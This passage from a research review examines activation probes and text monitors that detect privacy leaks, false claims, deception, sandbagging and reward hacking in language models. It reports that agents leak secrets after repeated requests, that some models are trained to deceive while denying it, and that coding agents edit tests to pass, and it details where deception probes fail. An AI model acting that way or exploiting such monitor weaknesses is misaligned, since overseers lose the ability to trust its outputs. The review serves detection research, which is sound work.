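The drift is therefore the linear score of the latest activation minus the score of the first, because the activations in between cancel out. If every conversation starts from the same activation, the subtraction only shifts the threshold. If the starting activations differ, for example because the agent holds different patients' files, the subtraction could remove irrelevant variation. Training on changes in activations may also produce better weights than training on single requests.

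In the insurance and scheduling scenarios, the probes reached 100% accuracy within about six turns. The earlier version of the paper used only 20 malicious and 20 harmless conversations per scenario, so each test set had six of each. A probe that catches all six malicious conversations could still have a true miss rate as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. In the insurance scenario, the slowest model's probe reached 100% accuracy only at turn 4, the same turn as the first leak in the test conversations.

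A harder test used mosaic attacks, which split one harmful request into several innocent-looking parts. The requests covered many harms besides privacy, including hate speech and criminal advice. In the earlier version, accuracy passed 80% after three turns and peaked above 85%. In the revision, which uses more conversations and has 180 in the test set, accuracy improves little beyond 150 training conversations.

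Malicious multi-turn conversations may stay on sensitive subjects or repeat a question after each refusal, so a probe could learn to recognize these patterns without learning when a conversation becomes improper. *SafeDream* (2026) therefore compares multi-turn jailbreaks with harmless conversations on the same topics. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies agents that encounter planted instructions, and pairs each attack with a "clean twin" taken from the same moment in a run of the same task without the planted text. For privacy, the twin could be the same conversation with someone entitled to the answers.

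### Predicting a disclosure

In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) used a linear probe to predict whether an agent was about to reveal a secret. The agent holds a secret such as a deploy token (a password for releasing software), which its operator has told it never to share. A second agent asks for the secret for up to 20 rounds, and the first often refuses several times before giving in.

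The probe reads the last token before the agent writes anything. On Qwen3 32B, it caught 82% of leaking calls, with a threshold set to flag 5% of calls from conversations where nobody asked for the secret. A text monitor without special training caught 26% at a similar false alarm rate. Raghav calculated AUROC only among calls from the same scenario and round, so the probe couldn't score well by learning that leaks tend to come early. The probe's AUROC was 0.98, but a classifier based on word counts reached 0.96 with the same training labels, so most of the probe's advantage over the text monitor came from training.

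The probe also flagged disclosures that the operator had permitted. It mostly detected that the agent was about to disclose something, and less whether the disclosure broke a rule. A system could use the probe as an early warning and check permission separately, but false alarms add up over many calls or a long prompt. Raghav found that stopping at any alarm would halt most harmless conversations.

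### From one context to another

Das and Fioretto found that the probe directions for insurance and scheduling were almost at right angles at every layer of Qwen 2.5 32B. They conclude that each context needs its own probe. This is plausible, since one probe has to detect questions about medical history and the other questions about a calendar. But they don't report how well the insurance probe classifies scheduling requests, and the angle alone doesn't show that separate probes are necessary. With thousands of dimensions and few distinct prompts, two probes can learn very different weights even if a single direction would work for both datasets.

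Two of the other studies tested transfer and got better results. Wang and colleagues' probe transferred from synthetic pairs to CONFAIDE. When Raghav trained on five scenarios and tested on the sixth, the average AUROC was 0.96 on Qwen3 32B. But the six scenarios share a template and a rule against revealing one secret, so they differ much less than a hospital and a job interview do. *PVDetector* (2026) builds new directions for each agent from examples that comply with or violate that agent's policy, so it doesn't rely on transfer. But it pairs these examples at random, so the directions may also reflect differences in topic.

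A probe may also stop working when the model changes. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) computed the direction between safe and leaky responses before and after training a model to be more helpful. In the last layer, the cosine between the old and new directions was −0.75, so the direction had largely reversed. A probe fitted to the original model could then score leaks as safer than proper answers. The corresponding directions for common-sense reasoning hardly moved. Das and Fioretto found a milder effect when they moved probes from a base model to its instruction-tuned version. Accuracy stayed perfect at some layers, but the gap between malicious and harmless scores became smaller and less regular. They recommend retraining the probes after every round of fine-tuning.

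Developers may not need a new privacy probe for every role, though. If probes for single attributes can be added together, as in the insurance scenario, Maria's assistant could use a health history probe when the insurer is asking and an income probe when the doctor is. This works only if the assistant can verify who is asking and the privacy norm depends only on that. If Maria consents to the insurer seeing her medical history, the insurer's questions about it become appropriate, and the system would need to record her consent and turn off the health probe.

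## False claims and dangerous advice

Whether an insurer may see Maria's medical history depends on who is asking and what she has agreed to, but whether "take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets every hour" is dangerous depends on a fact about the world. The usual limit for an adult is 4 grams a day, and someone who followed this advice would take 24 grams. Changing "every hour" to "every six hours" would keep the dose within the limit.

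A monitor that checks advice has to determine whether the stakes are high and whether the answer is wrong. The topic and the user's situation usually show how high the stakes are, but not whether the answer is wrong.

### Whether much is at stake

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations where a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. To create the training data, GPT-4o first invented pairs of situations with a shared setting, such as a teacher whose class discovers illegal chemical dumping and a teacher whose class runs a compost bin. It then wrote about 8,000 messages that people in such situations might send, in four languages and a range of tones and lengths.

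The researchers tested the probes on six datasets from other sources, including medical records, conversations between doctors and patients, and posts about mental health. Their main probe, an attention probe and so not strictly linear, had a mean AUROC of 0.916. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens did almost as well, so it seems that linear probes can read how much is at stake. The probe that read only the last token consistently did badly, probably because the relevant details are spread over the whole conversation.

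A classifier based on word counts did much worse than the attention probe. This may be partly because McKenzie and colleagues had removed training messages in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" gave away the label, which left the word-count classifier with less to learn from. But a classifier based on words nearly matched the probe on Gao's high-stakes requests.

Medium-sized text monitors had AUROCs similar to the probe's, and the largest did better. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best text monitor caught 55%. The researchers also combined the probe with text monitors by averaging their scores on the conversations where the probe was least certain. With most text monitors, the combination did better than either one alone. Even adding a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model that was worse than the probe improved the results, so the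 two must make partly different mistakes. The main exception was the strongest text monitor, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B. Combining it with the probe reduced the compute needed but did not improve accuracy.

Hand-written tests showed that wording still misled the probe. It flagged a message from someone who had gone through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Jokes, respectable language and harmless surrounding text sometimes lowered the scores of serious messages. For example, one request argued for "responsible money laundering", and a request for help with harassing people followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary.

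GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may partly reproduce GPT-4o's standard for what counts as high-stakes. But people who checked samples of the labels mostly agreed with them. The greater limitation for advice is that the probe doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. It should give both versions of the paracetamol sentence a high score, since both concern a subject where a mistake could hurt someone.

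### Telling true statements from false ones

Probes for truth address the second judgment. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics. For most topics, they made false statements by swapping entries in a table, so that hydrogen might get the atomic number 34 instead of 1. They trained a classifier on a model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on sentence vectors from BERT, a smaller and older model. These are the accuracies at the best layer of each large model:

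| Topic | Llama 2 7B | OPT 6.7B | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 92% | 81% | 54% |
| Inventions | 89% | 73% | 55% |
| Companies | 87% | 81% | 55% |
| Scientific facts | 83% | 68% | 53% |
| Animals | 78% | 61% | 52% |
| Chemical elements | 69% | 62% | 56% |
| Average | 83% | 71% | 54% |

BERT did little better than guessing, as we would expect if a statement's wording barely indicates whether it is true. "The atomic number of hydrogen is 34" has the same form as the true version, so a classifier has to rely on a model that encodes the correct number. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that results vary by topic because the models' training data covered cities and companies more than elements and animals, but they did not test this.

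They also ran a version of the control task. With shuffled labels, the classifier for OPT could fit only 62.5% of its training examples, compared with 86.4% with the real labels, so it couldn't have memorised most of what it learned.

The classifier has three hidden layers, so its success doesn't show that a linear probe can read truth from activations. *The Geometry of Truth* provided evidence that one can in sufficiently large models. Its linear probes transferred between topics and sentence structures, and changing the activations along the probes' directions affected whether the model treated a statement as true.

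In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that a model trained only to predict text learns such a direction because true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. If a page puts Paris in Italy, the next capital it gives is more likely to be wrong too, so a model can predict the page better by tracking how reliable the earlier text was. A one-layer model trained on data with this pattern first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly.

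### The problem of "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on LLaMA 30B, then tested the classifiers on negated statements. A classifier that detects truth should label "The earth orbits the sun" true and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" false. The table shows the range of accuracy over three late layers.

| Topic | Ordinary statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after more training |
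|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The classifiers in the last column were also trained on the ordinary versions of the test statements and on negated statements about the other topic, but they still did only slightly better than guessing.

Accuracy well below 50% suggests that a classifier has learned something systematic but wrong. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 if the subject and description belong together, as "the earth" and "orbits the sun" do, and 0 otherwise. A second number is 1 if the sentence contains "not" and 0 otherwise. The true statements are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the false ones are (0, 0) and (1, 1). As with Ann and Ben's medical records, no weighted sum of the two numbers can separate true from false. A probe trained only on sentences without "not" can succeed by using the first number,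 but it will then get every negated sentence wrong.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found almost exactly this in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained linear probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10, the probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both affirmative and negated statements. By then the model had combined the fact with the negation in a form that a linear probe could read.

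*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) had earlier identified a general direction that tracks truth whether or not a sentence contains "not", and a second direction that reverses with negation. Its classifier told simple true and false statements apart with 94% accuracy. Poulis and colleagues add that the relative strength of the two directions depends on the layer. At layer 7 of Llama, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. By layer 12 they explained equal shares, and in later layers the general direction explained more.

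Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers failed on negated statements even though they read late layers, so a poor choice of layer can't be the whole explanation. Their training data probably contributed more. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) retrained a non-linear classifier on negated statements instead of reusing one trained on ordinary statements. It performed as well on the negated statements as on the originals, so the activations held information that the earlier classifiers had not learned to use.

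Truth is also harder to read when checking a statement takes several steps. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, probes classified statements of single facts almost perfectly from early layers onward. For arithmetic, and for counting how many of five cities are in Germany, truth became readable only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts transferred less well to these tasks. To check the paracetamol sentence, the model has to recall the daily limit and multiply the dose by 24.

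### Truth or accepted opinion

Levinstein and Herrmann raise a second objection, which better training data can't fully resolve. Researchers can label only statements they are sure about, and the true ones among these are also the ones that are commonly believed, found in textbooks and easy to confirm online. A probe that detects any of these other properties would score as well on these labels as one that detects truth.

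In one of the more encouraging results on truth probes, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Probing the Geometry of Truth*) found that, in capable models, probes trained only on simple statements also worked on logical variations, short question answering and statements whose truth depends on a supplied text. They concede that their probes probably capture an overlap between accepted belief and objective fact. This limitation matters most for misinformation, because popular myths are false but widely believed, and some surprising claims are true.

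Haller and colleagues tested their classifier on four datasets, including TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and it had an AUROC of at least 0.75 on each. This is some evidence that activations can separate myths from facts, but the classifier was also trained on TruthfulQA, so it may have learned what popular myths sound like. Training on plain facts and testing on myths would be more informative.

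Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about transfer. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, they found that probe directions from seven datasets were largely at right angles to each other, and that training on a mixture of tasks did not solve the problem. Their findings conflict with those of Bao and colleagues partly because the probes predict different things. Bao and colleagues mostly tested whether a statement the model reads is true, while Azizian and colleagues tested whether the model's own answer to a question is right. The signs of a wrong answer may differ between, say, arithmetic and history.

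### Typos, translation and rephrasing

People asking for advice make typos and write less formally than an encyclopedia. Haller and colleagues added typos and stray punctuation to true and false statements, changed their word order, or translated them into French and Spanish. On the original statements, the linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as the altered text became less probable under the model, even though they retrained the probes on each altered version. Translation also lowered the AUROC, but without making the text less probable.

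Asking the model directly whether a statement was true was no more reliable, and on the simplest dataset the accuracy of this method fell faster than the linear probe's. The decline was about as steep for questions the model had answered correctly before they were altered. Some of the alterations were unlike anything a user would write, so the decline may be a different size in real conversations. But typos are common, and a truth probe tested only on clean sentences will probably seem more reliable than it is.

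Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, studied phrasing with pairs of harmful and safe statements. In some pairs the two statements differ only by "not". In others they use different words, as in "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". The researchers fitted linear probes to 16 models without telling them which statements were harmful. Each statement appeared once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and the probe learned to give the two versions decisive scores that add up to about 1. One of the measures is a contradiction index:

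p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

If the probe scores the safe statement at 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No", and the harmful one at 0.2 and 0.8, the index is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. If it scores both statements at 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No", the index is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the index differed by an average of only 0.073 between a set of pairs built entirely with "not" and a set that also included rephrased statements. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed the index by 0.322. The probes therefore responded much more to a change in meaning than to a change in phrasing. The word "not" alone could not have reliably distinguished harmful statements from safe ones, since it appeared in about half of each. Smaller models separated the pairs poorly. Only 1.6% of their layers reached 75% accuracy, compared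 with 28% in the larger models.

Most of these statements are stereotypes, which chat models have learned to reject, so the result may not extend to checkable facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried a similar method on statements about scientific facts and companies, accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and the probes had mostly learned to detect negation.

### Invented names, dates and citations

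Most research on truth probes uses single sentences that the model didn't write. A model giving advice writes several paragraphs, which may contain one invented detail among many correct ones. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained linear probes to find such details as the model writes them. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each name, date and citation in the model's replies and labelled each one as supported or not. The probe scores every token, and a detail's score is the highest among its tokens.

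They compared the probes with measures of the model's uncertainty. One of these, semantic entropy, samples several answers to the same question and checks how much their meanings differ. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Test data | Best uncertainty measure, AUROC | Linear probe, AUROC | Adapted model, AUROC | Linear probe, errors caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual replies | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 65% |
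| Long medical replies (HealthBench) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 65% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 86% |
| Maths solutions | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 69% |

Obeso and colleagues adapted Llama by training small additions to its layers together with the probe. This improved detection but changed the activations, so the result doesn't show what a linear probe can read from the original model. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that linear probes detect only shallow patterns and that non-linear probes do better.

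The probe did as well on medical replies as on general ones, although its training data contained no HealthBench prompts. It also worked on maths solutions, which usually have no names or dates to invent, so it had learned to detect more than fake citations. But the uncertainty measures, unlike the probe, had no labelled examples to learn from, and Obeso and colleagues did not train a text classifier on the same labels. Such a classifier might learn from the text alone that exact dates and page numbers are often wrong.

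A probe with a 10% false-alarm rate would flag about five of the details in a reply with 50 correct ones. Some of those flags may be due to errors in the labels. In a test with planted errors, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details as errors. Even so, Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for deployment. When they made the model decline to answer whenever the probe flagged something, reducing false answers by a worthwhile amount also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

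The medical result is the closest these studies come to a direct test of professional advice, but it measures whether details are real, not whether the advice is safe. "You can take ibuprofen with warfarin" names two real drugs, yet the combination can cause serious bleeding. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method has difficulty with errors in how real things relate to each other. Their training and test prompts also included questions about court cases, but they don't report a separate score for those. For financial advice, the nearest evidence is from Park and colleagues, who found that the category had little or no harm signal of its own. That is consistent with bad financial advice looking much like good financial advice, but it doesn't measure whether a probe can tell them apart.

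### When the model knows that a claim is false

A user might ask for an article claiming that vaccines cause autism. A model trained on the refutations probably represents the claim as false even while writing it, so a probe could in principle flag the article. A text monitor with access to the same facts could also flag it.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 replies from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight truth probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods. The probes did worst when the true and false answers came from the same character, presumably because they could no longer succeed by detecting the role-play. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing probes on misinformation.

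Better training data may help. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes trained only on cases where the truth determined which answer the model had to give. Such a probe can't distinguish the truth from the required answer, and tests on similar data don't reveal the problem. In the study's main example, a new probe was trained on cases where the truth didn't determine the required answer. It read the truth from the final layer with an AUROC of 1.000, so the information had been linearly readable all along.

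A probe that perfectly distinguished true statements from false ones would still miss some misinformation. For example, "Nobody in the trial had a heart attack" may be true but misleading if the trial lasted one day. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can reliably mislead without stating anything false. Whether a model intends to mislead is a separate question, and *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

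### When the model is mistaken or unsure

Models also generate false statements because they haven't learned the relevant fact. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a model that has written "Tiztoutine has a population of" and must continue with some number, even if the population of this Moroccan town never appeared in its training data. The model can't represent the number as false, because it hasn't learned the correct one. But it may represent the town as unfamiliar, and a probe can use this as a warning.

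Obeso and colleagues' probes probably rely partly on such signals. Their adapted versions also worked on text generated by other models, with AUROCs usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on the monitored model's own text. The monitored model was only processing the other models' text, so the probes can't depend entirely on a model's uncertainty while generating text. All of them did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models produce correct facts that a smaller model hasn't learned, so the smaller model's probe can't distinguish these facts from fabrications.

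A confident mistake is harder for a probe to catch. If a model learned a wrong dose from many websites, its activations may look the same as for a correct dose, and the probe won't flag it. A text monitor that uses a more knowledgeable model can help. Azaria and Mitchell used OPT 6.7B to generate 245 factual statements, about half of them true. Their classifier, which read OPT's activations, was at most 71% accurate on these statements, even with a threshold tuned on some of them, while GPT-4 was 84% accurate from the text alone. The comparison shows that a probe can be limited by what the monitored model has learned, but it doesn't show that text is better than activations, because GPT-4 was a far more capable model.

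### When the deciding fact is missing

Suppose someone with a sore throat asks whether to take amoxicillin left over from a previous illness. Answering yes could be fatal if the person has a severe penicillin allergy, but the message doesn't mention one, and no training data could reveal whether this person has it. Gao's information ceiling applies here too, and it limits a linear probe and the best text monitor equally.

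Much defamation can't be identified from its wording or from a model's general knowledge. "My neighbour was sacked for stealing", for example, may be true or a damaging lie. A text monitor that can search the news may be able to check a claim about a public figure, and a probe could identify which claims are worth checking, but there may be nothing to find about a private person.

A developer then has to decide how to treat claims that nobody can confirm. Obeso and colleagues labeled a detail as invented if their search found evidence against it or returned too little information. A probe trained on these labels would tend to flag an unconfirmed accusation against a private person. That may be a sensible precaution for a system that writes about people, but the probe would also flag true accusations, including those from someone reporting real abuse.

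A monitor can still detect that important information is missing. The amoxicillin question is plainly about medicine, and the reply either asks about allergies or doesn't, so both a probe and a text monitor have evidence to use. The training labels would have to mark replies that make a recommendation without asking for the facts it depends on. The monitor couldn't detect whether the user is allergic, but it could prompt the model to ask.

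## Deception and reward hacking by the model

A model deceives a user only if it states something it internally represents as false in order to mislead them. A model that recommends a dangerous dose because it learned the wrong figure is therefore not being deceptive. Reward hacking is related misbehaviour in which a model satisfies a grader without doing the task, such as when a coding agent deletes a test that its program fails.

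For deception and reward hacking, activations could hold more information than the text, because they also depend on the model's weights. Gao's information ceiling applies to harms that an ideal judge could identify from the conversation, but training can give a model a belief or goal that no conversation mentions. Cooney trained some models to assume that the user is female and to deny knowing the user's gender when asked. The denial reads like an ordinary model's honest answer, so a monitor given only the reply can't distinguish the two.

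### A probe trained on instructions to deceive

Many later studies use the probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) as a baseline. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each training pair has the same factual statement as the model's reply, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", but two different system prompts (the operator's instructions at the start of a conversation). One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe is a logistic regression trained to distinguish the two versions using the activations at the reply's tokens. Training leaves out the last five tokens, so in this example it uses only "The blue whale is the", which is not yet true or false.

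This design stops the probe from using the topic or truth of the reply, but it leaves a cue in the system prompt. A text baseline given the whole conversation could label every training example by looking for the word "deceptive". Attention can carry information about that word to the reply's tokens, so the probe may have learned to detect an intention to deceive or only a mention of deception in the instructions.

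The test settings were quite different from the training pairs. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip, and if it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information. Another tests sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on datasets like these. This is some evidence that the probe detects more than an instruction to lie, because nobody gives the trading bot one.

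Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary Alpaca replies. Cooney could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens. Suppose 95 harmless replies each have 200 tokens that score 0, and another five each have 10 tokens that score 3. Only 0.3% of the tokens score above zero, so a threshold just above zero seems to meet the 1% limit, but it flags 5% of the replies. Correcting the threshold lowered detection on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

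Even the corrected false-alarm rate applies only to Alpaca. Natarajan and colleagues found that the probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In another case, the system prompt told the model to act as Boeing's spokesperson and protect its reputation, and a customer asked whether the company had known about software problems before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive, apparently because the situation gave the model a reason to lie. A probe like this might also flag a summary of a fraud trial, and a low false-alarm rate on Alpaca wouldn't rule that out.

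### A wider range of lies

Natarajan and colleagues tested the same kind of probe on ten deception datasets, using replies from Gemma 2 9B. They also trained 16 probes with system prompts about particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The table gives AUROCs for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Original prompts | Best specialised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming the opposite of its own self-description | 0.984 | 0.985 |
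| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

An AUROC of 0.374 means the original probe usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. The choice of model may explain part of the drop from the earlier results, since Gemma 2 9B is small and Cooney finds that these probes work better on more capable models. The scores in the right-hand column are biased upward because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the test results. Across all ten datasets, the mean AUROC was 0.689 for the original probe, 0.721 for the best single probe chosen in advance, and 0.797 for the specialised probes.

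Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Each kind of deception may be linearly readable in its own way, or each dataset may have its own cues. Natarajan and colleagues favour the view that their probes read intent. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. But changing the system prompt changes its wording as well as the intention it describes, so this result doesn't show which of the two the probes read.

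Von Klinski and colleagues designed tests for particular cues. In one, the model has to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct answer breaks this rule, "(13)", and the wrong one follows it, "[11]". A probe that reads truth should rate the correct answer as more honest, while one that reads obedience should do the opposite. They also returned to the characters with false beliefs described earlier, such as a flat-earther. These are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

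| What the probe learned from | Characters, different system prompts | Characters, same system prompt | Correct answer breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Stories with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Such statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

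In the first column of results, only the false answers follow a prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther", so a probe can score well by detecting the role-play. When both answers follow the flat-earther prompt, two of the probes fall below chance. All but the last probe also fail the bracket test, so they seem to be partly detecting obedience instead of honesty.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the last probe partly on examples where the system prompt instructs the model to answer incorrectly, so obedience could not serve as a proxy for truth. Its perfect score on the bracket test was therefore expected, but its score of 0.976 on the characters shows that the better training data also helped elsewhere. Other such cues probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the bracket test and two similar ones, but it scored 0.171 on characters with the same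 system prompt.

These tests are fairer to a truth probe than to a deception probe. Under the shared prompt, the researchers inserted true answers that a model playing a flat-earther would not have written. A low score shows that the probe doesn't track whether the answer is true, but the probe could still detect an intention to mislead, because a model that plays a flat-earther on request may not be trying to mislead anyone.

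### Labelling an intention

To test a deception probe properly, researchers need examples in which they know the model meant to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks such examples. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. Deciding whether a reply fits this definition requires knowing the model's beliefs and goals, which researchers have to infer from its behaviour.

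A learned habit can look like a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice could have learned a response to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything. Testing how the behaviour changes when the listener is sceptical or already knows the truth can help to distinguish a habit from an attempt to deceive.

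Role-play can also make it unclear whether a reply is deceptive. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario in which a secret service agent hides a security breach from the president. Gemini denied the breach, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. This reply would count as dishonest under the benchmark's rules, although Gemini seems to have treated the request as fiction.

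A prompt can also change what a model represents as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it mostly kept answering as Qwen even when questioned. The statement "I am Qwen" was false, but Gemini may not have represented it as false.

Liars' Bench, a widely used collection of honest and dishonest replies, depends on this kind of inference. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that, in one set of examples, a reply counts as a lie if the system prompt told the model to deceive and the model gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly. This rule assumes that the belief the model shows in one conversation persists in another.

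In a different part of the benchmark, a user states a harmful purpose and the model picks a wrong answer that it avoids under neutral conditions. On an earlier version of that test, Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then openly said it had done so to frustrate the user. Cooney had another language model check the labels for Llama 3.3 70B on this part of the benchmark, and it disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. Some disagreements may be the checker's mistakes, but label errors at these rates would make even a perfect probe look unreliable.

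Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and deception is much easier to label when the model writes down a plan to deceive. But if researchers label deception only by written plans, they will label any unwritten deception as honest. A probe trained on these labels may learn to detect written reasoning about deception, which a text monitor could also detect.

### Models trained to lie

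Cooney used models' written reasoning to build examples with better evidence of what the models believe. Each of 13 models, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, was trained to have one of seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or deliberately failing maths questions in English. The models discuss the behaviour openly in their reasoning but deny it in their answers.

Cooney also checked whether these beliefs affected tasks outside the training data. For example, when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, a model trained to assume a female user chose the feminine form of "went". The Qwen 3.5 models trained on a hidden belief about gender acted on it in 60% of such cases, and the Qwen 3.6 models did so in 78%. This is better evidence of a belief than a single denial, though the models may partly have learned to write the expected reasoning.

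The next table compares lies that models were trained to tell with lies that the original models told when instructed to in a system prompt. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5. Cooney trained new probes for each model.

| Probe | Requested lies: balanced accuracy | Requested lies: AUROC | Trained lies: balanced accuracy | Trained lies: AUROC |
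|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The probes still ranked trained lies somewhat above honest replies, so badly placed thresholds explain part of the collapse in balanced accuracy. AUROC also dropped, which shows that the ranking got worse too. To find out why, Cooney put the instructions for the hidden belief about gender into a system prompt instead of training them into the model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method still had a balanced accuracy of about 0.5, so it doesn't seem to suit this kind of lie at all. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, which suggests that training the behaviour into the model made it harder to detect.

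A text monitor, GPT-5.5 Pro, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favours the monitor because it could read the written reasoning, and Cooney removed replies whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

Results for requested lies also depend on whether the model writes out its reasoning. On GLM-5.1, which does, the text monitor scored 0.98 and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.91. On Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't, the monitor scored 0.53 and the probe scored 0.84. Cooney removed the system prompt from the text monitor's copy of the conversation, but the activations still reflected it, so the probe may have done better on Llama because it could detect the instruction to lie.

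### Cheating on code

Reward hacking is easier to label than deception because it often leaves evidence in the code. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3 8B at programming problems. The model could read some tests and, in one version, edit them. Hidden tests checked whether its program worked. GPT-5.4 then examined the final files for shortcuts, such as altered tests or answers copied into the code. A human reviewer, helped by a language model, agreed with 97% of 305 sampled labels.

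Qwen rarely cheated unprompted, so the system prompts encouraged shortcuts. One told it to make the program print "ALL PASS" by any means necessary. Jiang and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each problem, so the probe always compared attempts with the same problem and instructions. It couldn't do well by recognising a prompt that invites cheating or a problem that is hard to solve honestly. This control is stricter than those in most of the deception studies. The average AUROCs were:

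| Monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B asked to judge the files | 0.785 |
| Word counts | 0.953 |
| 22 simple features of the final files | 0.985 |
| Activation probe | 0.987 |
| Several probes and the file features combined | 0.997 |

The probe rescales the activations, computes a weighted sum at each token, and averages the eight highest scores. Reward hacking was linearly readable in this setting, but the probe was barely better than a list of file features. GPT-5.4 assigned the labels from the files and test results, so a good text monitor should be able to reproduce them. The probe's practical advantage is that it can score an attempt while the model is still writing, in about an eighth of the time a typical token takes.

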